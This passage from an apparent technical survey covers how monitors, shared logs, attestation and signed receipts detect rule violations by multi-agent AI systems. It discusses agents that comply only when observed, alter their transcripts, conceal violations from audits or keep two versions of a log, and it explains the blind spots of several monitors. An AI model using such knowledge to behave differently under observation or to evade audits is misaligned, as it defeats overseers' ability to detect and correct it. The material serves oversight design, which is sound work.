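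However, the procedure can fail badly if the bound is wrong. Suppose A assumes $f = 2$, but C, D and E are all faulty. A catches C in a contradiction, so it now needs only two disjoint chains for its next conclusion. D and E both accuse G, which is innocent. A adds G to its list of faulty agents, concludes that it has found both, and from then on believes anything D or E tells it.

### Do the assumptions fit AI agents?

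Assuming arbitrary faults is probably too pessimistic for many deployments. The brain-in-a-vat proof requires that every part of A's record could be falsified at once. Reliable software that writes incoming messages into A's context, or a tamper-evident record that limits what agents can claim about the past, rules out some of the false runs. A also needs much less evidence when the possible faults are weaker. If agents can fail only by stopping or omitting messages, like the receiver that skipped acknowledgements, a single chain is enough.

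Even silence can then be informative. Fruzsa and colleagues describe an idea by Goren and Moses called a silent choir. Suppose that messages always arrive within a known time and that $f+1$ agents would each raise an alarm if they saw a violation. If none does, at least one correct agent saw no violation. This argument also works for byzantine agents, but it fails if messages can be delayed forever or if fewer than $f+1$ agents could have seen the violation.

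The results also treat knowledge as certainty, so one possible run in which a claim is false prevents A from knowing it, whether that run's chance is one in two or one in a trillion. If A has good reason to think that its record is almost never false, the possibility that it is a brain in a vat should hardly affect what it does.

The bound $f$ may be far too optimistic. It is easiest to defend when agents fail for unrelated reasons, as when separate machines break down. But several language-model agents may be copies of one model, with the same weights and similar instructions, so an input that leads one copy to break a rule may lead the others to break it too. Two message chains with no agent in common can still depend on the same model, so they don't guarantee independent evidence.

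Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of being faulty. If two agents fail independently, the chance that both are faulty is $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. If they always fail together, it is 5%, twenty times as high. If their failures are partly correlated, the chance is $p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is 5% and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 2.6%, roughly ten times the chance if they fail independently.

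Dependence also makes it harder to choose a safe $f$. With ten independent agents, the chance that more than one is faulty is about 8.6%, and the chance that more than three are faulty is only 0.1%. A designer can therefore greatly reduce the risk of exceeding the bound by raising $f$ from 1 to 3 and requiring more confirmations. If the ten agents always fail together, that risk is 5% for every $f$ from 1 to 9, so requiring more confirmations from the same model doesn't reduce it.

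The most striking difference is in what A should conclude after catching C breaking a rule:

| Assumption | Chance that B is also faulty |
|---|---|
| At most one agent is faulty | 0% |
| Each agent is faulty independently, with a 5% chance | 5% |
| B and C are copies that always fail together | 100% |

Real copies will lie somewhere between the last two rows, because they have different contexts and tasks. The theorems can't determine where, since they take $f$ as given. A designer would need to measure how often copies fail on the same inputs in a particular deployment. Until someone has done so, it seems wiser to count all copies of a model as one source.

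Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues note in *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) that a system can typically guarantee nothing once more than $f$ agents are faulty. As an alternative, they discuss detecting faulty agents, repairing them and bringing them back into the system. Some methods regularly replace each agent's local state with a version chosen by majority vote. If most of the agents were copies with the same fault, the vote would spread the error to the healthy ones. Other methods use a central unit built from especially reliable technology, which would be less likely to have the agents' faults if it used a different model.

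### How much a clean record should reassure A

Even if A can't be certain that B follows the rule, it can estimate the probability that B breaks it. Suppose 5% of agents break the rule in 10% of their tasks, and the rest never break it. A observes B in 20 tasks, where it would notice any violation, and finds none.

A violator would get through 20 tasks without a violation with a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A compliant agent always would. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is a violator is now

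$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9^{20}}{0.05 \times 0.9^{20} + 0.95} \approx 0.6\%.$$

After 20 clean tasks, the probability is about an eighth of what it was, and the chance that B breaks the rule in its next task has fallen from 0.5% to about 0.06%.

This calculation assumes that violators behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. If they comply whenever they are observed, a violator is as certain as a compliant agent to get through the 20 tasks without breaking the rule. The probability that B is a violator then stays at 5%, however many tasks are observed, and B still has a 0.5% chance of breaking the rule in each unobserved task.

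If violators are a mixture of the two kinds, ordinary observation can't lower the probability that an agent is a violator below a certain limit. For example, if half of the violators comply when observed, 20 clean tasks reduce the probability to about 2.9%. With more clean tasks, it approaches a limit of 2.6%.

A can learn more if violators sometimes fail to notice that someone is observing them. Suppose they recognise observation 90% of the time, and so break the rule in only 1% of observed tasks. After 20 clean tasks, the probability that B is a violator is still about 4.1%. A needs about 210 clean tasks to lower it to the 0.6% that 20 tasks gave before. Making observation harder to recognise can therefore help more than observing more often.

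Copies of one model are problematic as witnesses, but it is easier to learn from observation whether they comply. With ten independent agents, the chance that at least one is a violator is about 40% at first, and about 6% after A has observed each of them in 20 clean tasks. If the ten are copies that are either all violators or all compliant, every task provides evidence about all of them. The chance then falls from 5% to far below one in a billion after the same 200 tasks. But this requires that the copies share their dispositions despite different instructions and contexts, and that they don't behave differently when observed. If they comply whenever someone is watching, the chance that all ten are violators stays at 5%.

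## When do agents' observations settle whether a rule was broken?

Even if every agent is honest and nothing in its record is false, violations can go unnoticed because each agent sees only part of what happens. Pooling the agents' observations sometimes solves this problem, but there is no general method for finding out in advance whether it will.

### Misses and false alarms

In Bulling and colleagues' framework, a monitor returns "violation" only if every run it has not ruled out breaks the rule. They call a monitor *sound* if it returns "violation" only in runs that break the rule, and *complete* if it returns "violation" in all runs that break the rule. A monitor with both properties is *sufficient*.

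Honest observation guarantees soundness, because the actual run is always among the candidates. Completeness is harder to achieve. On the four runs of the payment example, A never returns "violation", so it raises no false alarms but misses the violation in run 2. Neither property is worth much alone, since a monitor can be sound by never raising an alarm or complete by always raising one.

Monitors that are not sufficient individually can be sufficient together. Bulling and colleagues combine monitors by keeping only the runs consistent with every monitor's observations. Combining A's and C's observations in the same way gave them distributed knowledge of the violation in run 2. In one of the paper's examples, a rule requires exactly one of two conditions to hold. For instance, exactly one of two servers must be running, and each of two monitors observes a different server. Each monitor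 always returns "undecided", because compliance also depends on the server it can't observe. Together, the monitors can detect which servers are running and so determine whether any run complies.

The monitors in this example need to share their observations rather than their verdicts, because both verdicts are "undecided" whatever happens. In the payment example, though, sharing verdicts is enough. A returns "undecided" only if there was a payment, and C only if it gave no approval. So if both return "undecided", anyone who knows how these two monitors work can conclude that B broke the rule.

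Some rules concern a total that no single agent sees. Suppose the agents may together spend at most 100 credits a day on an outside service, and their requests go through two servers. Agent A sees 60 credits spent on one server, and Agent B sees 60 spent on the other. Neither can tell whether the total is above 100. If they add their figures, they find that the total is 120, so someone has broken the rule.

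This works because A and B see different charges. If their views could overlap, some credits might be counted twice, and a double count of 20 or more would mean the true total was within the cap. The agents would then have to compare individual charges, for example by transaction number.

Instead of communicating, A and B could each raise an alarm when they see more than some threshold. With a threshold of 100, they never raise a false alarm, but they miss the case where each sees 60. With a threshold of 50, they never miss a violation, because if the total is above 100, at least one server has more than 50. But A then raises a false alarm if it sees 60 and B sees 10. Any threshold between 50 and 100 allows both kinds of error.

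### Replacing a rule with one that a monitor can enforce

A designer who can't improve the monitor may be able to change the rule instead. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) call a monitor perfect for a rule if it can always determine whether a run complies, and imperfect otherwise. When a monitor is imperfect for a rule, they show how to find the closest rule for which it is perfect.

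In their example, cars on a stretch of ring road may not exceed 60 mph. Cars drive at 60, 70 or 80 mph, and a camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it can't distinguish a car at 70, which breaks the rule, from one at 60, which complies. The closest enforceable rule is therefore "no car may exceed 70 mph". Every car that breaks this rule also breaks the original one, so no driver is penalised unfairly, but drivers going 70 mph escape a penalty.

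The general method applies to rules with a trigger and a deadline. An obligation requires something to happen after the trigger and before the deadline. A prohibition forbids something during that period. The monitor has a fixed list of yes-or-no questions that it can ask about each state of the system, and the new rule may refer only to their answers. The method resolves every doubt in the agent's favour:

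| Part of the rule | In an obligation | In a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | counts only if it certainly occurred | counts only if it certainly occurred |
| Required or forbidden behaviour | counts as done if the agent may have done it | counts as done only if the agent certainly did it |
| Deadline | counts only if it has certainly arrived | counts as soon as it may have arrived |

Alechina and colleagues prove that the resulting rule is optimal, meaning that no other rule the monitor can enforce without unfair penalties misses fewer violations.

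Alechina and colleagues require this to hold in every system that fits the designer's background knowledge, not just the current one. Suppose B currently makes payments at night only when it has no approval. A ban on payments at night would then catch only real violations, but if B's schedule changed, the ban would penalise payments that C had approved. The method can take exponential time, and they show that this is probably unavoidable, given a standard assumption in cryptography.

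Now suppose the payment log shows whether C gave prior approval, but only for payments above $1,000. The closest enforceable rule is then "no payment above $1,000 without prior approval". If the log contained no information about approvals, the closest enforceable rule would forbid nothing, since C might have approved any payment A sees.

Alechina and colleagues point out that agents need to know which rules are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But an agent that learns the enforceable version of a rule also learns what it can get away with, such as paying $900 without approval. If missing a single violation could do great harm, a designer might prefer to treat doubtful cases as violations, as the 50-credit threshold does for the spending cap, and have a person check for false alarms.

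### When pooled records lose the order of events

Pooling records doesn't help if none of them contains the missing fact. The four runs of the payment example left out a fifth, in which B breaks the rule by paying the invoice before C approves it. If A sees only payments, C sees only approvals, and they have no shared clock, then A's record contains one payment and C's contains one approval in both run 1 and run 5. Even someone with both records can't tell whether B complied.

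With more invoices, the number of possible orders grows quickly. Suppose each approval covers any one later payment. Three approvals and three payments can occur in 20 different orders, of which only 5 comply, and the pooled records are consistent with all 20. The records would settle the matter if they showed four payments and only three approvals, because at least one payment must then have lacked approval, whatever the order.

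If the clocks are accurate enough, A can tell from timestamps whether C's approval came before B's payment. For example, if each clock is within two seconds of the true time, timestamps more than four seconds apart are enough to establish the order. C can also create a random number with each approval, which B must include in the payment. B is very unlikely to have included the number before C created it, so A can establish the order without a clock.

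### Can a designer check in advance that pooling will be enough?

It was easy to see that pooling works for the spending cap and fails for the order of approval and payment. In a larger system, a designer might want a program that checks this. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved that no program can do so for every system. The result holds under the following conditions, which Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) also describe:

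- A run is a sequence of events, with no limit on its length.
- Both the set of possible runs and the set of compliant runs are *regular*, meaning that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise them.
- Each observer sees only certain types of event. It sees these in the right order, but doesn't see what happens between them.
- All the observers send everything they have seen to a coordinator, which has to decide whether the run complied.

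The coordinator can always tell whether the rule was broken if no compliant run looks the same to every observer as a run that breaks it. Tripakis calls this *joint observability*. A program can check whether a system with one observer has this property, but with two or more observers the problem is undecidable, which means no program can answer it correctly for every system.

A second observer makes it harder for a program to search for two runs that look alike, one compliant and one not. With one observer, the program can build both runs side by side, adding each visible event to both at once. It only has to store the current state of each machine, and there are finitely many combinations. With two observers, the runs have to match in what A sees and in what C sees, but the two sequences can interleave differently in each run. One run may be a thousand approvals ahead of the other and a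 thousand payments behind. The program has to keep track of this gap, which can grow without limit.

This obstacle to monitoring concerns only whether the records will be enough in *every* possible run. Once a particular run is over, the coordinator can always check whether its records are enough to tell whether the rule was broken. Only finitely many arrangements of the visible events fit the records, and a program can test whether compliant and non-compliant runs are both consistent with those arrangements.

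A designer can also prove joint observability for a particular system, as with the spending cap, where simple addition is enough. If pooling is not always enough, a program that tries longer and longer pairs of runs will eventually find two that look alike. If no such pair exists, the search may never end, and the designer can't tell whether to keep waiting.

Designers can also build the system so that the question becomes decidable. If runs have a maximum length, a program can compare them all. If the coordinator collects the records after every ten events, it could receive only finitely many batches, and it can treat the series of batches as the view of a single observer. Designers could instead require that in every run at least one agent can judge compliance on its own. This condition is stricter than joint observability, but a program can check it.

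### Inferring actions that nobody saw

Adding monitors may be too expensive, and changing the rule may be impossible, for example if it is a law. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) instead uses the actions a monitor sees to work out some of those it doesn't.

They illustrate this with three robots that move between six offices, *a* to *f*. The rule forbids a robot to enter an office that is occupied when the robot sets off. Robot 1 starts in *a*, robot 2 in *d* and robot 3 in *e*, and the monitor knows this. It has cameras in only some of the corridors. In the first step, it sees robot 1 move from *a* to *b*, and doesn't see the other two move. In the second step, it sees robot 3 move from *a* to *b*.

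Robot 3 must therefore have been in *a* after the first step. It started in *e*, so it must have moved to *a* while robot 1 was still there, and the monitor can conclude that it broke the rule. Robot 2 could have moved only to *a* or *e*, both of which were occupied at the start. The monitor therefore knows that robot 2 also broke the rule, even though it doesn't know which office robot 2 entered. A monitor that relied only on the moves it saw would have detected neither violation.

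Robot 2 had no permitted move. Criado and Such suggest such cases can help reveal badly designed rules, and note that detecting a violation doesn't establish that the agent was responsible for it.

Their *full reconstruction* method searches for every combination of unseen actions that fits what the monitor knows about the situation before and after. It accepts an action only if it appears in all of these combinations. The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so they also developed a faster, approximate method:

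1. For each agent whose action the monitor didn't see, list all the actions that would fit.
2. If there is only one, conclude that the agent took it, and update what is known about the situation.
3. Use the new information to shorten the other agents' lists, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. If every action left on an agent's list is forbidden, record a violation, even though the exact action is unknown.

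Criado and Such tested the methods on simulated robots that chose their moves at random. Each simulation lasted 100 steps, and they ran it 100 times with random corridors and cameras. In buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, the monitors detected the following shares of violations:

| Corridors with cameras | Using only observed moves | Approximate method, exact move known | Approximate method, exact move unknown |
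|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras in 40% of the corridors, the approximate method detected 52% of violations (the sum of the last two columns), compared with 31% for the ordinary monitor. Full reconstruction was practical only in small buildings, where it detected 68% of violations with the same camera coverage, compared with 32% for the ordinary monitor. In those buildings, the approximate method identified the exact move in 67% of violations, almost as many as full reconstruction, and detected another 5% without identifying the move.

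In another experiment, Criado and Such generated the agents, actions and rules at random. When the monitors had a 40% chance of observing each action, the approximate method detected 68% of violations in the larger simulations, compared with 35% for the ordinary monitor. In the smaller simulations, full reconstruction detected 56%, the approximate method 45% and the ordinary monitor 32%. Actions could depend on what other agents did at the same time, which the approximate method partly ignores. The monitors could always see when an agent did nothing, which probably made violations easier to detect.

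These results depend on an accurate model of what the agents can do. The monitor must know every available action, when an agent can take it and what it changes, and the situation must change only through the agents' actions. This could be realistic for an agent with a few narrow tools. If only B can make transfers from an account and the balance has fallen by $400, A can infer that B paid out $400. An agent that can run arbitrary code has far too many possible actions to list. The simulated robots also did not try to avoid the cameras, and an agent that tried to might leave much less evidence. Criado's *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* addresses a related problem, in which a monitor has limited observation resources and chooses which to deploy.

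### Monitors that have to communicate

Sending everything to one coordinator can be slow, and an attacker could obtain all the information from that coordinator. In *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, Testerink, Dastani and Meyer instead consider a network of monitors that share observations with each other. The network needs a protocol that determines which observations each monitor sends to which others, and a designer needs to know that the protocol is enough to detect violations.

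Achilleos, Anastasiadi and colleagues, in *Epistemic logic for verifying runtime verification communication protocols*, use the logic of knowledge to prove this for one protocol. Their rule requires a certain event to occur, at each moment, in every part of a system or in none. For example, ten copies of a customer-service agent might have to switch to a new price list in the same round. Each copy has its own monitor, which detects only whether that copy has switched.

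Achilleos and colleagues arrange the ten monitors in a ring. A monitor that sees the switch sends one message to its neighbour on the right, and a monitor that doesn't see it sends nothing. This takes at most ten messages per round, compared with 90 if every monitor told every other what it saw. If some copies have switched and others haven't, somewhere in the ring a monitor that saw the switch is next to one that didn't. The one on the right notices the difference because it either receives a message without having seen the switch or sees the switch without receiving a message.

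The proof has to show how a monitor gains knowledge from silence. Suppose the monitor on the left did not see the switch, so its neighbour receives nothing. The neighbour knows that it has not learned of a switch, by one of the introspection axioms. It also knows that it *would* have learned of one if the monitor on the left had seen it, so it can conclude that the monitor on the left saw no switch.

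This argument requires every message to arrive within the round. If a monitor crashes after its copy has switched, its neighbour wrongly concludes that the copy hasn't switched, and may raise a false alarm or miss a real difference. Having each monitor send an explicit "yes" or "no" would reveal the crash, but would take exactly ten messages per round. Achilleos and colleagues prove their result for only one protocol and one rule, and leave a general method for future work.

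Crashes also make it harder for monitors to give a verdict. Suppose A has seen 60 credits spent and is waiting for B's figure, but B's monitor may have crashed. If A waits, it might wait forever. If it has to choose immediately between "compliance" and "violation", either might be wrong, because spending on the other server could be zero or another 60 credits. A therefore needs at least a third verdict, "undecided". Reporting the figure of 60 would be more useful still, because the others could add it to B's if they recover B's record.

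### Monitoring language-model agents with temporal logic

For language-model agents, the relevant events are often hard to find in long stretches of text. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that splitting the check between a language model and an ordinary program works better than giving a language model the log and the rule and asking it whether the agent complied. In the paper's system, TRAC, the language model labels each step with the basic facts that are true there, such as "the agent made a payment". The program then checks whether the sequence of labels satisfies the rule.

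The rules are formulas of linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For a single invoice, the payment rule is

$$(\neg \mathit{pay}\ \mathcal{U}\ \mathit{approve}) \lor \Box\neg \mathit{pay}.$$

The left side of the formula means that no payment occurs before an approval, and the right side means that no payment ever occurs. After each step, the program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. If neither an approval nor a payment has occurred, the formula stays the same. If an approval comes first, the formula becomes "true", and nothing B does later with this invoice can break the rule. If a payment comes first, it becomes "false", and the program reports a violation. Alamdari and colleagues prove that these verdicts are always correct if the labels are correct.

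A monitor can never detect violations of some rules, even with perfect labels. For example, a rule might say that if a valid invoice arrives, the agent must eventually pay it. After a year without payment, the agent could still pay tomorrow, so the verdict remains "not violated or satisfied yet". A monitor can detect a violation only if the rule sets a deadline, such as 30 days.

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language-model judges on logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals in a text game or ran simulated science experiments. The agents had to follow rules about the order of events, for example that one package must arrive before another. Over 40 runs, TRAC consistently had the highest F1 scores, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. With a small model as the labeller, it did better than the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.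 Giving the judges perfect labels didn't reliably help them, so their main difficulty was probably keeping track of events over time.

A test with artificial logs supports this explanation. The judges had to say whether one event occurred after another. Smaller models made more mistakes once the events were about 10 steps apart, and their answers became almost random as the distance grew. Frontier models remained accurate up to 1,000 steps on this simple rule, but they also got worse with distance on a more complex one. None of the models could use external tools for temporal reasoning. A judge that can write and run a short program might avoid these mistakes, and newer models may do better even without a program.

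The comparison measures only TRAC's labelling errors, because Alamdari and colleagues determined the right answers by running the same checking program on perfect labels. This is reasonable if the formula expresses the rule correctly, but a designer may make mistakes when translating a vaguely worded rule into a formula. The researchers translated the rules by hand in two of the three environments.

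An extended version of TRAC can also prevent violations. It samples what the agent might do over the next three steps and intervenes if a violation looks likely. It can pick the safest of five sampled outputs, remind the agent of the rule, or take the next action from a model instructed only to follow the rule. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

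*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a system that places a monitor between an agent and its tools, where it can block an action before it happens. C-Trace enforces four principles of European data-protection law, including the principle that consent must come before processing. Suppose a user writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday", and the agent tries to send a marketing email. C-Trace looks for a consent event in its record, finds none and blocks the email. Only the application's own consent mechanism can create such an event, so the user's claim has no effect.

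C-Trace also relies on a separate component to correctly label the kinds of personal data in each message or tool call. When this component worked perfectly, none of the attacks that Kahani and colleagues tried succeeded. When they added 10% noise to each category of data, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the false-positive rate reached 16%. That many false alarms could make the monitor burdensome to use, even though the rules are simple to check.

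These two evaluations concern a single agent's log, in which events have a definite order. With several agents, a monitor would first have to combine their logs, and the combined log might not show whether C's approval came before B's payment. Sending all the agents' tool calls through one monitor like C-Trace would avoid this problem, because the monitor could record the approval and refuse any payment that arrived before it. It could also add up the charges from both servers and block the one that would take the total above 100 credits.

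## When can a shared record of agents' actions be trusted?

A's conclusions about B have rested on a log that A could take at face value. Suppose instead that B keeps the payment log itself, on a server where A and C can read it. A can rely on this log only if it meets four conditions, and B may get away with a violation if any one of them fails:

- *The log is complete.* If B can leave payments out, it can make an unapproved payment and record nothing.
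- *B cannot alter it.* If B can edit old entries, it can pay first, wait for C's approval and then change the time of the payment.
- *All readers see the same version.* If B can show A one log and C another, both may look compliant even though B broke the rule.
- *Someone can read it correctly.* If the log runs to millions of words, it may contain clear evidence of the violation that nobody notices.

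Cryptography handles altered entries and conflicting versions well, but finding missing entries requires a second source of information. Language-model agents also leave such long records that reading them has become a separate problem.

### How a log can reveal that someone changed it

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system in which networked machines keep logs of their own messages and check each other's. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Any change to the text gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The fingerprint of each log entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

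$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k)).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins texts end to end, and $s_k$, $t_k$ and $c_k$ are the number, type and content of entry $k$.

Suppose entry 1 is an approval, entry 2 a payment and entry 3 another approval. If B later changes the payment entry, its fingerprint $h_2$ changes, and so does $h_3$. Anyone who kept the old $h_3$ can recompute the chain and find that it no longer matches. But if nobody else kept a fingerprint, B can recompute the chain, and the altered log will look sound.

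B must therefore give out fingerprints as it adds entries. In PeerReview, B signs the number and fingerprint of its latest entry with a private key that only B has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Haeberlen and colleagues call this signed statement an authenticator. It commits B to that entry and all earlier ones. If B cannot later produce a log that matches, whoever holds the authenticator can prove to others that B tampered with its records. B can still rewrite entries added since its last authenticator, so it should issue authenticators often.

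Whether a log can be trusted depends partly on who holds its checkpoints. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's log is signed and hash-chained, but nobody outside the company that operates the agent holds a checkpoint. An operator with the signing key could replace the entire log, so Zhao recommends that another party hold a checkpoint.

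Agents sometimes interfere with their records. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, examined transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It reported that about 7% of them contained altered passages (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

If agents can destroy evidence, checking more often may not help much. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an October 2026 economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, in which an agent chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to spend hiding the violation. More frequent audits deter some violations, but they give agents that still break the rule more reason to hide it. A drop in detected violations could therefore mean better concealment. In the model, rare random audits can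 deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot tell in advance which actions the auditor will check, and the penalties are strong enough. Gans and Holden have not tested this prediction on deployed agents.

### Finding what the log leaves out

A hash chain protects only the entries that B writes. If B never records a payment, the chain is still intact and every signature is valid. If B records an approval that C never gave, B's signature shows only that B wrote the entry.

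To find such errors, A needs a record, such as the bank's statement, that B does not write and that comes from a system every payment must pass through. A should look for payments that appear in only one of B's log and the statement. B left out any that appear only on the statement and probably invented any that appear only in the log.

Zhao's case shows how this works when three parties each write a record. A company states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, its policy requires a person to approve a "grant", a permission from an authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent keeps a log, the server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every delivery. Zhao considers three emails:

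| Email | Agent's log | Server's record | Gateway's record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | names a grant | a person approved the grant before sending | matching delivery | complied |
| 2 | a confirmation in the chat interface, but no grant | no grant | delivery | violation |
| 3 | no grant | missing for that hour | delivery | undecidable |

The verdict on email 2 depends on the server's record being complete. If some grants were missing from it, the absence of a grant would prove nothing, as with email 3. Incomplete records can hide violations or make a compliant agent look guilty. Even for email 1, an auditor can't tell from the records whether the person understood what they were approving.

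An independent record can also be incomplete. A payment from an account that A does not know about would appear neither in B's log nor on the bank statement. Zhao therefore holds that these records cannot rule out actions that bypassed every recorded path.

Real records are often incomplete for ordinary reasons. METR randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had sent each other, and searched its transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on their message board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. METR could measure the gaps this way only because it had a separate copy of the message board.

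PeerReview requires the receiver of every message to acknowledge it, which creates a second record of the message. When B sends A a message, B attaches an authenticator, which is a signed commitment to its own log entry, and A returns one for the entry it made on receipt. B can't add a message from A to its log without A's authenticator, and if B leaves out a message it exchanged with A, its log contradicts a signature that A holds. But if two faulty agents exchange a message, both can leave it out of their logs.

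### Comparing copies to catch an agent with two stories

Suppose B manages a budget of 100 credits and may not promise more than that in total. It promises 80 credits to A and 50 to C. It keeps two logs that are identical up to entry 6. Entry 7 is the promise of 80 credits in the log B shows A, and the promise of 50 in the log it shows C. Each log has a valid hash chain and complies with the rule.

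PeerReview assigns each agent a set of witnesses, who are other agents with the job of checking it. If D is one of B's witnesses, it can expose B as follows:

1. B attaches an authenticator for entry 7 to each promise. The entries differ, so the fingerprints do too.
2. A and C forward their authenticators to D.
3. D asks B for all the entries between the earliest and latest authenticators it has, and recomputes the fingerprints.
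4. A single log cannot match both authenticators for entry 7. B's two signatures prove that it kept two versions.

If B instead puts both promises in one log, D can see that it promised 130 credits.

C might try to protect B by not forwarding B's authenticator. PeerReview therefore has C's witnesses look for it in C's log and send it to D. Otherwise, C could act on B's promise and pass its effects on to others without B's witnesses knowing.

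### What PeerReview guarantees

The witnesses also check whether B behaved correctly. D obtains B's new log entries and feeds the recorded inputs to a copy of the software that B is supposed to run. D then compares the copy's outputs with those in the log. If they differ, D has proof that B departed from its protocol, and any correct agent can repeat the check. Haeberlen and colleagues then call B *exposed*. If B does not answer a request or acknowledge a message, the other agents only *suspect* it until it responds.

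PeerReview provides these guarantees:

- If an agent breaks its protocol in a way that affects a correct agent, directly or through a series of messages, every correct agent eventually exposes at least one of the faulty agents involved or suspects it forever.
- If an agent never acknowledges a message from a correct agent, every correct agent eventually suspects it forever.
- No correct agent ever exposes another correct agent or suspects it forever.

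The signatures make evidence much easier to pass on. With only unsigned reports, A needed $f+1$ disjoint chains to rule out that faulty agents had invented a violation. In PeerReview, a proof against B can reach A through a single intermediary, even a faulty one, because nobody can forge B's signature.

D still can't detect a fault that never affects a message, or one that only other faulty agents could observe. It also can't tell from B's log whether B reported an outside event correctly. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Discovering that error requires other information, such as a satellite image. And D detects faults only after they happen, which is too late if the damage is irreversible.

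The guarantees hold only if messages between correct agents always get through when repeated often enough, and if each faulty agent has at least one correct witness. If up to 100 of 1,000 agents are faulty, every agent needs 100 witnesses to ensure that at least one is correct. The number of messages grows with the square of the number of agents, so Haeberlen and colleagues put the practical limit at hundreds of agents, based on their experiments.

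Far fewer witnesses are needed if a designer accepts a small risk. Let $\varphi$ be the largest share of agents that may be faulty, $N$ the number of agents, and $P_f$ the acceptable chance that some agent has only faulty witnesses. Then each agent needs

$$\psi = \frac{\ln\left(1-(1-P_f)^{1/N}\right)}{\ln \varphi}$$

witnesses. With 1,000 agents, a tenth of them faulty, and a 1% risk, this comes to 5 witnesses instead of 100. But the formula treats the witnesses' faults as independent, which is unrealistic if they are copies of one model.

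Replay is also harder with language-model agents. PeerReview requires each agent's software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so D's copy might decline a payment that B made even though both ran the same model. Recording the random choices would help if the rest of the computation were exactly repeatable.

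Even perfect replay can miss violations of the payment rule. If B's model tends to pay unapproved invoices, D's copy will make the same payments, and D will find no discrepancy. PeerReview detects departures from the software an agent is supposed to run, so it detects violations of the payment rule only if that software follows the rule. To check whether B followed the rule, D could run a program such as TRAC on B's log. PeerReview's signatures and witnesses would still be useful, because they make it harder for B to give D a false log.

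### Proving what is running

A could read the check in the payment software's code, but it did not know whether this was the code that was running. Attestation is meant to close that gap. A typical scheme works like this:

1. A sends the machine a new random number.
2. A chip in the machine takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, and signs it together with A's number. The software has no access to the chip's key.
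3. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read. The random number shows that the answer isn't an old one.

Haeberlen and colleagues point out that this approach needs special hardware, a trusted operating-system kernel, and an infrastructure for certifying both hardware and software.

Attestation could let A know that B complies with the payment rule. If A has established that the code refuses every unapproved transfer, that the code is running, and that B has no other way to pay, then run 2 is impossible. Most of this assurance comes from what A learns from the code, and attestation shows that the machine is running that code.

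If B is a language model, A can use a fingerprint of B's weights and instructions to check which model is running, but nobody can yet tell from the weights whether that model will pay an unapproved invoice. The same model with the same instructions may refuse one invoice and pay another because of a persuasive attachment, and an attestation of B would be equally valid in both cases.

Proof of identity is still useful because it can link an agent to other evidence about it. If A tested B on Monday, attestation can show that nobody replaced B's model before Friday's payment. A then has reason to apply Monday's results to Friday, as long as B doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

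The fingerprint also has to cover enough of the system. Zhao considers the claim that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented. To support that claim, the records must identify the model, the versions of the tool descriptions it uses, and controls such as the approval gate. If they identified only the model, they would not show that an operator had removed the approval gate.

### Identities and receipts for AI agents

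Several proposals from 2026 would have agents' actions produce signed receipts. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents while they run, requires a receipt to include:

- the tool, its parameters and the time
- the context in which the system made the decision
- the person on whose behalf the agent acted, the service account and the particular agent
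- whether the system allowed the action, and under which policy
- any approval, with the approver's identity
- the result
- a signature that others can check offline.

With such a receipt, A could tell which of several copies of B made a payment and for whom.

Some of these details are easy to leave out. Zhao examines a draft standard for agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that B sent an email, but might not show whether B was allowed to email that recipient.

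The value of a receipt also depends on who signs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiver of an action sign the receipt. For a payment, the receiver could be the bank. The paper also describes a commercial product in which a proxy between the agent and its tools signs a receipt for every call. The agent can't forge a receipt because it has no access to the keys. But the proxy is part of the operator's systems, so an outsider who doesn't trust the operator would learn more from the bank's signature.

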